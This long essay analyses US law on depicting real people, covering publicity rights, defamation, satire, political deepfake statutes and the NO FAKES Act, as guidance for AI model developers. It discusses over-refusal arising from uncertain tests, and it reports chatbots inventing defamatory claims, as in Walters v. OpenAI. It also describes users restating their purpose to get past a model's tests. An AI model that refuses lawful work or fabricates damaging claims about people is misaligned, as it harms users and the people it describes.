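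The Rogers test was more predictable for a long time, mainly because it was so lenient. The New York Law Journal (2019) reported that trademark owners had generally done badly under it and that the Ninth Circuit had, until recently, rejected all their claims. The Supreme Court's dog toy ruling has since made the test's scope less certain. The relatedness test is similarly predictable for works about a person, since nearly any film or story about someone is related to them. It becomes unpredictable when a work only alludes to someone or uses their voice without being about them.

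The predominant purpose test is harder to predict, because judges must rank motives that people often hold at once. Balancing is probably the least predictable of the six. Two judges can agree on every fact about the arrest picture and still reach different answers because one cares more about satire and the other about elections. Strict scrutiny is fairly predictable once a judge decides to use it, since few restrictions survive it, but it is hard to know when a judge will use it.

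### Would models agree with each other?

AI models might apply a vague test more consistently than people do. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided a hypothetical dispute about a car accident. The judges had to choose between two states' laws, one of which limited the victim's damages. Some judges had a firm rule to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had a looser standard, under which they had to choose whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

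The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 percent of the time. They did better under the rule than under the standard, though the evidence for that difference was borderline. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same materials 200 times, and it was correct every time under both the rule and the standard. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges may have departed from the law because a limit on damages seemed unjust, so some of their "errors" may have been deliberate.

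The result is encouraging for a developer, but it applies only partly to depictions of real people. The experimenters designed their standard to have one right answer, the law of the state where both people lived, while there is no such answer to whether a picture is mainly the artist's own expression. Posner and Saran also cite an earlier study that repeatedly asked models to decide the same legal disputes, in which some models changed their answers on up to half of the questions. Those models were older, and newer ones may be more consistent.

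A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared the grades that models and people gave to legal reasoning about European human rights cases. The models graded consistently, but each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer could therefore find that its model gives the same verdict on the cloned love song a thousand times, and that most lawyers and singers think the verdict is mistaken. To measure predictability properly, the developer would need human reviewers as well as repeated runs of the model.

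### How much speech each test blocks

The relatedness and Rogers tests block the smallest amount of lawful speech. They protect realistic films, unflattering novels and plays about the dead without making a judge decide whether the work is creative enough. Strict scrutiny protects speech just as strongly where it applies. The whole-work version of the transformative use test protects stories nearly as well, but it doesn't protect plain portraits nearly as well.

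The identity version does worse because it counts accuracy against a depiction. This weakness doesn't show in the table because none of the eight requests is an accurate biography. If the user asked for a faithful dramatization of the civil rights leader's best-known speech, the identity version would protect it much less than invented dialogue, even though a history lesson should put accuracy first. The predominant purpose test threatens people who create for a living, because a novelist who sells the senator story has a commercial motive that a hobbyist lacks.

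An uncertain test can also suppress speech that it would eventually protect. Kadri recounts that lawyers for Donald Trump threatened in 2016 to sue the painter Illma Gore over an unflattering nude portrait of him. All six tests would probably have protected Gore, as they protect the toddler cartoon. But Kadri worries that many courts protect a depiction of a real person only because it gives voters accurate information, and neither the portrait nor the cartoon does that. Winning can also take years. The soldier's lawsuit over *The Hurt Locker* lasted from 2010 to 2016. Kadri expects artists who face such risks to make their portrayals less realistic or leave real people out.

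Uncertainty can also make a model refuse too often, because refusing is the safest response to every "unclear" entry in the table. The balancing test has five such entries, more than any other test, so in practice it could block more speech than a stricter test with clearer limits.

### Changing the excuse or the scenery

Users can exploit each test in a different way. If the user adds six of the actor's old characters to the T-shirt, gazing down from the clouds, the whole-work version may protect the shirt, as it protected the Woods print, even though people still buy the shirt for the actor's face. The identity version would ignore the added characters and clouds. If the user instead says the shirt is a comment on celebrity, the predominant purpose test may protect the unchanged drawing. To pass the relatedness test, the user with the cloned love song can add a verse about the singer.

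The Third Circuit discussed an example from a Screen Actors Guild brief, in which a company puts the Dalai Lama and the Pope in a violent shooting game and lets players change their appearance. The judges said the editing feature would not excuse the company, but added in a footnote that the game might still be transformative, because putting spiritual leaders in such a violent setting could itself carry meaning. They were right to leave that open. The example shows why decoration is hard to discount, since the same gunfight could be a satire on religion and violence or just a way to sell a game using two famous faces.

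Balancing is the easiest test to manipulate because almost any fact can affect the result, including a purpose that the model cannot check. In Posner and Saran's earlier *Judge AI* (2026), models, unlike human judges, ignored how sympathetic a party was, which should help a model resist a sad story that has no legal relevance. But purpose is relevant under both balancing and the predominant purpose test, so a model that follows either one faithfully has to give the user's claim about purpose some weight, and better reasoning will not change that.

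Changing the stated purpose does little under the Rogers test, since the answer depends mainly on what the work contains. But a user can still deceive people with a realistic picture by leaving out any explicit claim that it is genuine. Counting implied deception as well would close much of this gap. A teacher who wants the arrest picture for a lesson might then get a version with a visible label in the frame. That different answer would be fair because the picture itself has changed, not just the stated purpose.

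### One test or several?

Post and Rothman conclude from the conflicting rulings that "one size will not fit all". They argue that courts must match their review to the interest the person is trying to protect, and that a single test for every interest can produce only chaos. The eight requests support their argument. The actor on the T-shirt has lost a fee, the president shown under arrest has lost control of what the public believes about him, and the colleague has lost some dignity. Asking how creative the picture is gives a reasonable answer in the actor's case but almost no help in the other two.

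The Third Circuit took the opposite view when it chose the transformative use test. It wanted a framework that was flexible but "uniformly applicable", and it thought the test explained the results of several earlier cases that judges had decided without it. Even people who dislike that test have a good reason to prefer a single rule, because artists can plan around it and judges can refine it over time. With several rules, the parties first have to argue about which one applies.

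Extra steps give judges more chances to disagree. Under Post and Rothman's scheme, a judge has to identify the interest, classify the communication and decide whether a fair use exception applies. If two judges agree on each question 90 percent of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all three only about 73 percent of the time. They may still reach the same result for different reasons, but a developer should expect a scheme with several parts to be somewhat less predictable.

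The argument for one rule would be stronger if the existing rules were more predictable. The football judges had a single test and agreed in fewer than half of the possible pairings. A simple rule is easier to predict only if its central question is easy to answer, and it is hard to say whether a work is "transformative". Reviewers might agree more often if they answered three questions, such as "Is this an advertisement?", "Would a stranger take this for a real recording?" and "Does this degrade a private person?", instead of one question about creativity. This is a guess, but a developer could check it by giving the same reviewers both sets of questions.

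A predictable rule can also be consistently wrong. Five of the six tests protect the caricature of the colleague. If a developer adopted any of those five as its only rule, its model would draw the colleague as a pig every time, and users would soon learn that it always accepts requests to ridicule private people.

The better choice is for a model to apply the same set of narrow questions to every request. The model then doesn't have to decide in advance which interest is at stake, so that source of disagreement disappears. Users also can't get a favorable test by describing an advertisement as art, because the question about deception applies to art too.

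This approach restricts some legitimate speech. If each of four questions flags 5 percent of harmless requests, and no two flag the same request, the model will flag 20 percent of harmless requests. That would be a serious burden if every flag led to a refusal, but a much lighter one if a flag on the arrest picture led the model to add a label or draw the scene as a cartoon.

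## Satire, fiction and public figures

Satirists object to labeling images like the arrest picture. They have sued several states over laws that required such labels, and two federal judges have held that a compelled label would "kill the joke".

Parody imitates a recognizable work or style for comic effect or ridicule, as a mock advertisement does. Satire uses humor to criticize people or institutions, and it doesn't have to imitate anything. A hoax can look like either, but its maker wants people to keep believing it. For example, a fake video of a senator resigning to become a lighthouse keeper is funny only to viewers who realize that she hasn't resigned. If the video showed an ordinary resignation and was meant as a hoax, it would stop working once viewers realized this.

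Deadpan satire is harder to classify because it looks like real news. The fact-checking site Snopes investigated a story from the satirical website The Babylon Bee in which a federal appeals court overturned the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Snopes first rated the story as having no basis in fact and only later marked it as satire. A model asked to write something similar has to check whether a reader without any context could tell that the draft is satire.

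### The minister and the mock advertisement

In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advertisement for the liqueur Campari, with a photograph of Jerry Falwell, a Baptist minister and prominent conservative campaigner. Campari's real advertisements were interviews with celebrities about their "first time" tasting the drink, a play on the phrase's sexual meaning. In the fake interview, Falwell recalls drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The page had a small-print warning at the bottom not to take the parody seriously, and the table of contents listed it as fiction.

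Falwell sued for libel (written defamation), invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge threw out the privacy claim, which concerned the use of Falwell's name and picture. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the page as describing real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for his distress.

All eight justices who took part in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) voted to reverse the award to Falwell. He had argued that the law could protect ordinary political cartoons without protecting something as outrageous as *Hustler*'s parody of him. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied that cartoonists often set out to wound, and mentioned an early cartoon of George Washington as an ass. He granted that public debate would lose little if courts had a principled way to separate such cartoons from the parody. But he doubted that one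 existed, and he was sure that outrageousness wasn't one, because jurors could use it to punish opinions they disliked. Falwell therefore had to prove that the parody contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice, and it contained no statement that anyone would believe.

Developers who ask human raters to mark down "offensive" depictions of politicians face Rehnquist's problem. The raters will find jokes about their own side more offensive, and a model trained on their ratings will pick up the same bias. Asking raters what viewers would believe leaves less room for taste.

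*Hustler* is a weaker guide to realistic media because the magazine's readers could see the whole page, including the small print. If a user asks for the same interview as an audio recording in the minister's voice, somebody may post a ten-second clip that leaves out both the outhouse story and the disclaimer.

### Who counts as a public figure

The rule applied to Falwell comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Civil rights supporters had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to raise money for Martin Luther King Jr.'s legal defense. It contained several errors, such as saying that Alabama authorities had arrested King seven times when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the Montgomery police, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award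 because Sullivan had not proved actual malice.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) dealt with private people. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a police officer. A magazine published by the far-right John Birch Society falsely called Gertz a Leninist and implied that he had a criminal record. The justices held that a private person can recover damages for actual harm without proving actual malice. Each state can choose its own standard, usually negligence, but cannot impose liability without fault.

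The justices treated private people differently because officials and celebrities can usually get the press to carry their side of the story, and most of them accepted scrutiny when they sought office or fame. Gertz had written books and served in civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors at his trial had heard of him.

In *Gertz*, the Court also recognized people who are public figures on one subject only, because they have chosen to take a prominent part in a particular controversy. If a parent leads a campaign to close a school, cartoonists may mock her harshly over the campaign, but her divorce remains a private matter.

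When deciding whether to satirize a real person, an AI model should consider whether the person holds power or has joined a public argument, and whether the joke is about that. These are better questions than how famous the person is, though a model could easily confuse fame with public status. Few readers of *The New York Times* would have recognized Sullivan's name, yet he ran a police force. A model that allows satire only of people it has heard of would refuse to ridicule an obscure county sheriff. It might also allow jokes about a teenager who became famous through one embarrassing video, although she neither sought attention nor has any good way to reply.

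### Publicity law and defamation law pull in opposite directions

Suppose one user wants to sell mugs with a tennis champion's face, and another wants to sell mugs with a local schoolteacher's. In many states the champion has the stronger publicity claim, because her face has provable market value. The teacher may have no claim in a state that requires market value. If both users also published false stories accusing the women of taking bribes, the champion would have to prove actual malice to win a defamation suit, while the teacher would usually have to prove only that the writer was careless.

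A model that followed only publicity law would protect celebrities but neglect private people, while following only defamation law would make it too permissive toward advertisers who use famous people's faces.

The two bodies of law mostly concern different requests, so they conflict less than they seem to. Fame is a good reason for caution when the user is selling something, since a star's endorsement is worth money and people may believe it, but it is a reason for more freedom when the user is commenting on the star. Private people deserve care in both cases. The teacher has no endorsement income to lose, but she would reasonably object to appearing in a stranger's advertisement, and a cruel cartoon of her adds little to any public debate.

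Letting famous people veto all pictures of themselves would treat the two situations as the same. Falwell would presumably have joined an opt-out list like the one OpenAI has offered public figures. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on realistic replicas, excludes parody for much the same reason.

### When fiction becomes defamation

A story labeled as fiction can still defame a real person if readers recognize them in it and reasonably take its damaging events as facts about them.

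Paul Bindrim, a California psychologist, ran nude group therapy sessions. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended one after signing a promise not to write about it, and then published a novel about a therapist who bullies and swears at his patients in similar sessions. She changed his name, hair and build. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeals court still ruled for Bindrim, because people who knew his sessions could recognize him and believe he actually treated patients that way.

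Kimerli Pring, a former Miss Wyoming, lost on the second condition. *Penthouse* magazine published a story about a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming who makes a man levitate during a sex act. A jury awarded Pring more than $25 million, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict in 1982 because no reasonable reader could think the story described real events. That reasoning is sound for the levitation but weaker for the rest of the story, since readers could dismiss the levitation and still conclude that the real woman was promiscuous.

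Satire can pass this test even when it fools some people. In 1999 a judge in Denton County, Texas, ordered a 13-year-old detained over a violent Halloween story he had written for school. The *Dallas Observer* responded with a satirical article in which the same judge jails a six-year-old for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Some readers believed it, and the judge and the district attorney sued. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper. The court considered what a reasonable reader would think after finishing the whole article, not what the most gullible or hurried reader might think. The article's clues included a religious group with the acronym GOOF.

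Actual malice is awkward to apply to fiction because every novelist knows that the story is untrue. The judges in Bindrim's case found actual malice partly because Mitchell knew what had happened at the session she attended. Another California appeals court took a more sensible view in Olivia de Havilland's lawsuit over *Feud*. De Havilland had also complained that the series showed her saying things she never said, and the judges answered that writing fiction about a real person is not in itself actual malice. If it were, no public figure could appear in a novel saying anything she had not said.

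These cases suggest that plausible stories are the dangerous ones for a model to write. A user's story about a senator who takes a bribe from a talking walrus is safe, and so is a political thriller that readers will know is invented. A realistic story in which a neighbor with a slightly altered name poisons dogs is more dangerous, because people on his street will recognize him and may well believe it. The model could make the neighbor a composite character, move him to another town or have someone else commit the crime without spoiling the plot.

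### False statements that nobody asked for

Chatbots also invent damaging claims when the user wants facts. In 2023 Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit filed by a gun rights group. ChatGPT told him the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, sued OpenAI for defamation.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial judge ruled for the company without a trial, for three independent reasons:

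- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the statement as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, and he established within a couple of hours that the claim was false.
- Walters could not show fault. The judge found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and none of the actual malice that Walters had to prove as a public figure.
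- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not recover presumed or punitive damages either.

Riehl was an unusually careful reader with inside knowledge of the gun rights group. The judge's first reason would be much less persuasive if a landlord had asked about a prospective tenant, believed the answer and turned the tenant away. The tenant would also be a private person with a measurable loss, which would weaken the other two reasons. *Walters* is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely placed him at the 2021 Capitol riot, but he settled in August 2025 without a ruling on the question.

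The model's duty to avoid invention depends on what the user asked for. Readers expect invention in a satirical sketch, but in a summary of a lawsuit, a single invented sentence is enough to harm the person it describes. A general warning elsewhere on the screen is lost when the user pastes that sentence into an email.

### Laws against political deepfakes

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put "parody" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video without saying it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills about election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according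 to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

One of the laws, AB 2839, restricted spreading "materially deceptive" election material. The term covered digitally made pictures, video or sound that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, if they were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election. Satirists could publish such material only with a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody. The minimum size for the notice was so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos. Anyone who received the material could sue.

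In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court in Sacramento ruled for Kohls, The Babylon Bee and a lawyer who wanted to share their work. Applying strict scrutiny, he accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home. But he held that the state had restricted far more speech than necessary. It could have relied on defamation law and fact-checking, or banned only narrower falsehoods, such as lies about when and where to vote.

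Three of his other objections apply equally well to a badly written model policy:

- The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but ignored fakes that helped one. A realistic clip of the senator rescuing a child from a flood would deceive voters just as much as her false resignation.
- Nobody could say in advance what would hurt a candidate. Mendez imagined a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please her supporters and repel everyone else.
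- The state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video, which had prompted it.

A model can avoid the second problem by assessing only whether viewers would believe that a significant invented event had happened, without trying to predict votes.

The other California law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label similar material after users reported it. Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so he did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), he also accepted the argument that platforms could not know what every candidate had or had not said. At least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 elections alone. A model is better placed than a platform to identify an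 invented quote, because it composes the senator's words itself.

### The same video under Minnesota's law

Minnesota went further and made it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The law covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and it has no exception for satire. Candidates for state or local office who break it can lose their nomination or office.

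Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for it in 2023 and later shared Musk's unlabeled post of the Harris video. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against both in *Kohls v. Ellison*, in an opinion by Colloton (2026). The judges held that Kohls had no standing to sue because a reasonable person would not believe a video that he labels as parody, so the law does not cover it. Franson had standing because the law might well cover the unlabeled version, but the judges refused her an injunction because she had waited more than sixteen months to seek one. They did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

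In a request for a rehearing, which the court denied, the lawyers for Kohls and Franson argued that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video, and that the statute depends only on how realistic the video is (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). The argument has some force as a reading of the statute, but the judges' approach is sensible as an account of what audiences believe, because people watch a video differently when they have read the word "parody" above it. Under that approach, the same file can be lawful on Kohls's channel and possibly criminal on Franson's.

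X Corp., which owns the platform where Musk and Franson shared the video, is also suing over Minnesota's law. In December 2025 a judge rejected its Section 230 claim for lack of standing because X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The company's constitutional challenge remained open, and by August 2026 the court was holding Kohls and Franson's case for possible coordination with X's.

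| Law | Whom it restricted | How it treated satire | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People who spread harmful election deepfakes | Legal only with a prescribed notice | Unenforceable against the plaintiffs since August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | Exempt | Blocked for X and the video site Rumble; the state's appeal was pending in August 2026 |
| Minnesota | Anyone who spreads a realistic deepfake to influence an election | No exception, but the Eighth Circuit excludes labeled parody | In force, with challenges pending |
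| Hawaii Act 191 | People who recklessly spread deceptive election media | Legal only with a notice | Struck down in January 2026 |

Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked Hawaii's law, which carried up to 30 days in jail for a first offense, after The Babylon Bee sued. Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) calls the result an important victory for satire. Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. In September 2026 a federal judge found it probably unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026) and barred the state from enforcing it against a former legislator and his political action committee (O'Neil, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026). The Babylon Bee has also sued New Mexico over a similar requirement, which it says "spoils the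 joke" (The New York Sun, *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*).

### Does a label spoil the joke?

Mendez thought California's notice would ruin satire, and Park agreed. The Federalist's *In a big win for free speech judge blocks hawaii law* (2026) quotes her view that Hawaii's notice would change the "content, intended effect, and message" of the plaintiffs' work. The objection is strongest for deadpan humor, where the pleasure is in working out that the story is false. A notice that covers the screen gives that away and also hides the picture.

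But jokes often still work with a label. *Hustler* put a disclaimer on its Falwell page, and Kohls put "parody" in his title. Neither label stopped people from getting the joke, and Kohls's video went viral. Mendez rejected a government requirement that speakers add a large notice with official wording. His ruling leaves a private company free to have its model put a few small words in the corner of a frame.

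Whether labels work is a separate question. Minnesota tried to prove that political deepfakes are hard to counter, but one of its experts had used ChatGPT to help draft his declaration, which cited articles that do not exist, and the judge excluded it. Published experiments are more useful:

- **Unlabeled fakes.** In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren on a sample of 5,750 Americans. The deepfake video convinced more than 40 percent of those who saw it, but fake audio and text did about as well.
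- **Humor labels.** In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen showed 218 people false political posts. Belief fell when a note identified the publisher as a source of humor. They found no benefit from warnings by fact-checkers or other users.
- **AI labels.** In a 2024 study of 4,976 people in the US and Britain, Altay and Gilardi found that labeling a headline as AI-generated made people trust it less, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline "false".
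- **Warnings before a video.** In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants still let the confession influence their judgment after a warning that it was fake, even when they believed the warning.

None of these experiments tested the judges' assumption that a label makes satire less funny. They do suggest that wording matters. Viewers can learn how to take a clip from the label "satire" but not from "made with AI", because producers now use AI for plenty of accurate material too. The last result is a reason not to rely on labels for the most damaging content. A realistic video of the senator confessing to bribery may lower people's opinion of her even if they read and believe the label. The findings on text are also a reason not to treat requests for text as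 harmless. A fake news report of her resignation, in the format of a real agency, could fool as many people as a clip.

The label's position also matters. Kohls's video was labeled in its title, which Musk's post left out, so the label was lost just as the video reached an enormous audience. A label inside the picture survives reposting better, but it intrudes more on the joke.

A model can often avoid misleading viewers by making the satire obvious in the image itself. If a user wants a photorealistic picture of the president under arrest for a satirical website, the model could have the officers use balloon-animal handcuffs, or charge him with stealing the moon. Some users will want a straight picture because the joke is in the article below it. The model could then offer to put a small "satire" mark in the frame and decline to produce an unmarked version, since the picture will circulate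 without the article. It should be stricter about false voting instructions. A realistic clip of an election official announcing the wrong polling date can cause people to miss their chance to vote, and a satirist can make nearly any point about elections without one.

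## Realistic replicas, impersonation and consent

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a television commercial for Ford. Her agent refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her.

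Ford's advertising agency had a singer imitate Bette Midler's voice in a commercial. The agency had permission from the song's copyright owner and never used Midler's name or picture, but Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*, held for the Ninth Circuit that she could sue. He wrote, "To impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity." Under his rule, an advertiser commits a tort in California if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Midler won $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*.

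The makers of the Doritos commercial that imitated Tom Waits argued that they had copied only his style, which anyone may do. The jury found that they had imitated his voice, not just his way of singing. Judge Boochever's opinion in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) upheld nearly all of the $2.6 million award, which included punitive damages and legal fees. A model that generates speech can use the same distinction between style and voice to tell a user who wants a gravelly blues singer from one who keeps adjusting the result until it matches Waits.

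Both rulings protect voices that the public already knows. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were not famous. Anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr paid them $1,200 and $400 for recordings, after assuring them that these were for research or internal tests. The actors later sued the AI company Lovo, alleging that the clients were Lovo employees and that the company was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

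In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), Paul Oetken, a federal trial judge in New York, let part of the case continue. New York's century-old statute on the use of a person's identity for advertising or trade now covers voices, and he held that it could apply to a digital clone. The actors could also pursue claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. But he dismissed their trademark claims because the voices were what Lovo was selling and did not identify the source of the service. Copyright gave the actors little protection against new speech generated with the clones, since the copyright in a recording doesn't stop someone from making a different recording that sounds like it.

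Midler's case involved deception, because listeners thought she was singing for Ford. Lovo's customers had probably never heard of Lehrman or Sage and weren't misled about who endorsed the product. If the allegations are true, the actors lost control of their voices, and possibly paid work, even though no one impersonated them.

### Depicting someone and impersonating them

Impersonation depends on what the audience believes about the real person's part in the content, and it can happen in any medium:

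| Medium | Depiction | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A comic diary of the senator under the user's own byline | A press release in her office's format announcing her resignation |
| Image | A cartoon of the president in handcuffs | A photorealistic arrest picture with a news agency's credit |
| Voice | A birthday song in a singer's voice, played to guests who know how the host made it | A phone message in a grandson's voice asking for bail money |
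| Video | The senator resigning to keep a lighthouse as the podium slides into the sea | The senator resigning at an ordinary podium |
| Role-play | A simulated physicist in a study app that tells pupils he is simulated | An account in an actor's name that assures fans he is typing |

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or appearance in something they did not do. The press release impersonates the senator but contains no digital replica, so a model that checks only for realism would miss it. The same model would refuse the birthday song, which is a digital replica but impersonates nobody.

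Realism still matters because someone can turn a realistic file, such as the birthday song, into an impersonation by changing its caption, while the cartoon would still be a cartoon. The model has more influence over role-play than over a file because it is there when the audience asks whether the physicist is real. It should answer truthfully even if the user told it to stay in character.

Laws on replicas differ in whether they focus on consent or deception. The most detailed American proposal focuses on consent.

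### What the NO FAKES Act would cover

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It is the fourth version of the proposal since 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The details below come from the text the Senate Judiciary Committee reported on June 24, 2026.

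The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which the person did not perform, or in which someone has materially altered the fundamental character of their performance. Ordinary remixing and remastering with the copyright holder's permission do not count.

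This definition leaves out cartoons, human impressionists and text such as the fake press release. It would not cover Hedwig's imitation of Midler because no computer generated Hedwig's voice, so Midler would still have to rely on state law.

Two kinds of conduct would create liability:

- **Making a replica available to the public without permission.** A user who posts the cloned love song would be covered. One who plays it at home would not. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes the bill as also covering people who produce replicas, but the liability clause in the reported text concerns making them available to the public.
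- **Offering a product or service for making unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people.** The product must be designed mainly for that purpose, have little other commercial use, or be marketed for it. An app that sells a named singer's voice would be at risk.

Under a safe harbor for general-purpose models, a company would not be liable for a user's replica just because it supplied the tool, unless the tool belongs to the second category. This is sensible, since a video model can make millions of clips that depict no real person. It also means that the user who posts a clip would carry most of the legal risk, and many users won't know this. A model that makes the love song could include a note that selling it without the singer's permission may be unlawful.

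To be liable, an individual would also have to know, or deliberately avoid finding out, that the material is an unauthorized replica. Individuals could avoid liability by taking the material down as soon as they can after learning of the violation. A platform would generally become liable for content that users upload only after it receives a valid notice or a court order.

An individual who loses would owe $5,000 per work, and a company that is not an online service would owe $25,000. An online service would also owe $25,000 if it had tried in good faith to follow the rules. Otherwise, it would owe $5,000 for every copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. The injured person could instead claim actual losses plus the violator's profits if these were larger. Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations.

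A disclaimer would not be a defense, so a singer could sue over an album in her cloned voice even if the cover said she was not on it. That is reasonable because the album competes with her own records whether or not buyers know she didn't sing on it. But the rule also means that a replica can be unlawful even if a disclaimer keeps it from deceiving anyone.

### The exclusions and the tests they resemble

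The bill excludes several uses from liability. Its drafters did not adopt any court's test by name, but most of the exclusions have a close relative among the judicial tests:

| Excluded use | Closest judicial test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| News, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is the subject or "materially relevant" to it | Relatedness | Slight relevance is not enough |
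| Documentary, historical or biographical portrayal of the person as themselves, even if partly fictional, unless it falsely seems to be an authentic recording in which they took part | Rogers | Implied deception counts |
| "Bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, if "consistent with the public interest" | Predominant purpose and ad hoc balancing | A judge considers sincerity as well as public benefit |
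| Fleeting or negligible use | Whole-work version of transformative use | Only the amount matters, not the creativity |
| Advertisements for any of these works, if the replica is relevant to the work | Relatedness | The advertisement may be open about selling the work |

None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. The biographical exclusion is also limited for replicas in songs that accompany a film or video, unless the First Amendment protects them.

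The biographical exclusion is the best designed. It protects a realistic drama about a real person unless viewers would take the drama for a genuine recording, and a model should use the *Rogers* test the same way. A miniseries with a digital Olivia de Havilland could qualify if its presentation made clear that she had not taken part. The producers would have to make this clear through the work as a whole, because a disclaimer alone is not a defense.

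The satire exclusion has no such condition about false impressions. Someone who posted the ordinary podium resignation could call it deadpan satire, and a judge would have to decide whether it was "bona fide" satire and whether it served the public interest. Those tests raise the same problems as the predominant purpose test and balancing. They might also harm honest satirists, since Rehnquist's reasoning in *Hustler* gives judges good reason to distrust their own sense of which mockery benefits the public.

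Creativity alone would not excuse a replica under this bill. In Hosford's imagined Indiana Jones film, made without Harrison Ford's consent, the digital Ford would play an invented character. The film would not portray him "as the individual", so the biographical exclusion would not apply. A new plot and dialogue might satisfy the whole-work version of the transformative use test, but not the bill. This result is right for a film that replaces an actor's labor. It is harsher on a student who posts a short surreal film starring a digital Ford as an astronaut, unless the film comments on something or the student gets permission.

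### Taking a clip down and putting it back

Most people would encounter the law through its takedown procedure, since few can afford a lawsuit. It works like this:

1. The person depicted, or a representative, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the material. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that no exclusion applies.
2. The platform removes the material as soon as practicable and notifies the person who posted it. Sites that mainly host users' uploads must also remove later uploads of the same file, which they recognize by its digital fingerprint.
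3. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake. The counter-notice needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary, and the person must accept the authority of a federal court.
4. The platform may then restore the material, but only after at least 14 days. If the sender sues in the meantime, the material stays down.

An electronic signature is enough for the original notice, so filing a complaint is much easier than answering one. Timing is a bigger problem for political satire. If a user posts the lighthouse clip ten days before an election and the senator's office has it removed, the platform cannot restore it before the vote without losing its safe harbor, and the bill does not require it to restore the clip even later.

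The drafters tried to deter abuse. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. That is a serious penalty for a campaign office that sends notices against obvious jokes. But the user has to sue to collect it, and the election will be over by then.

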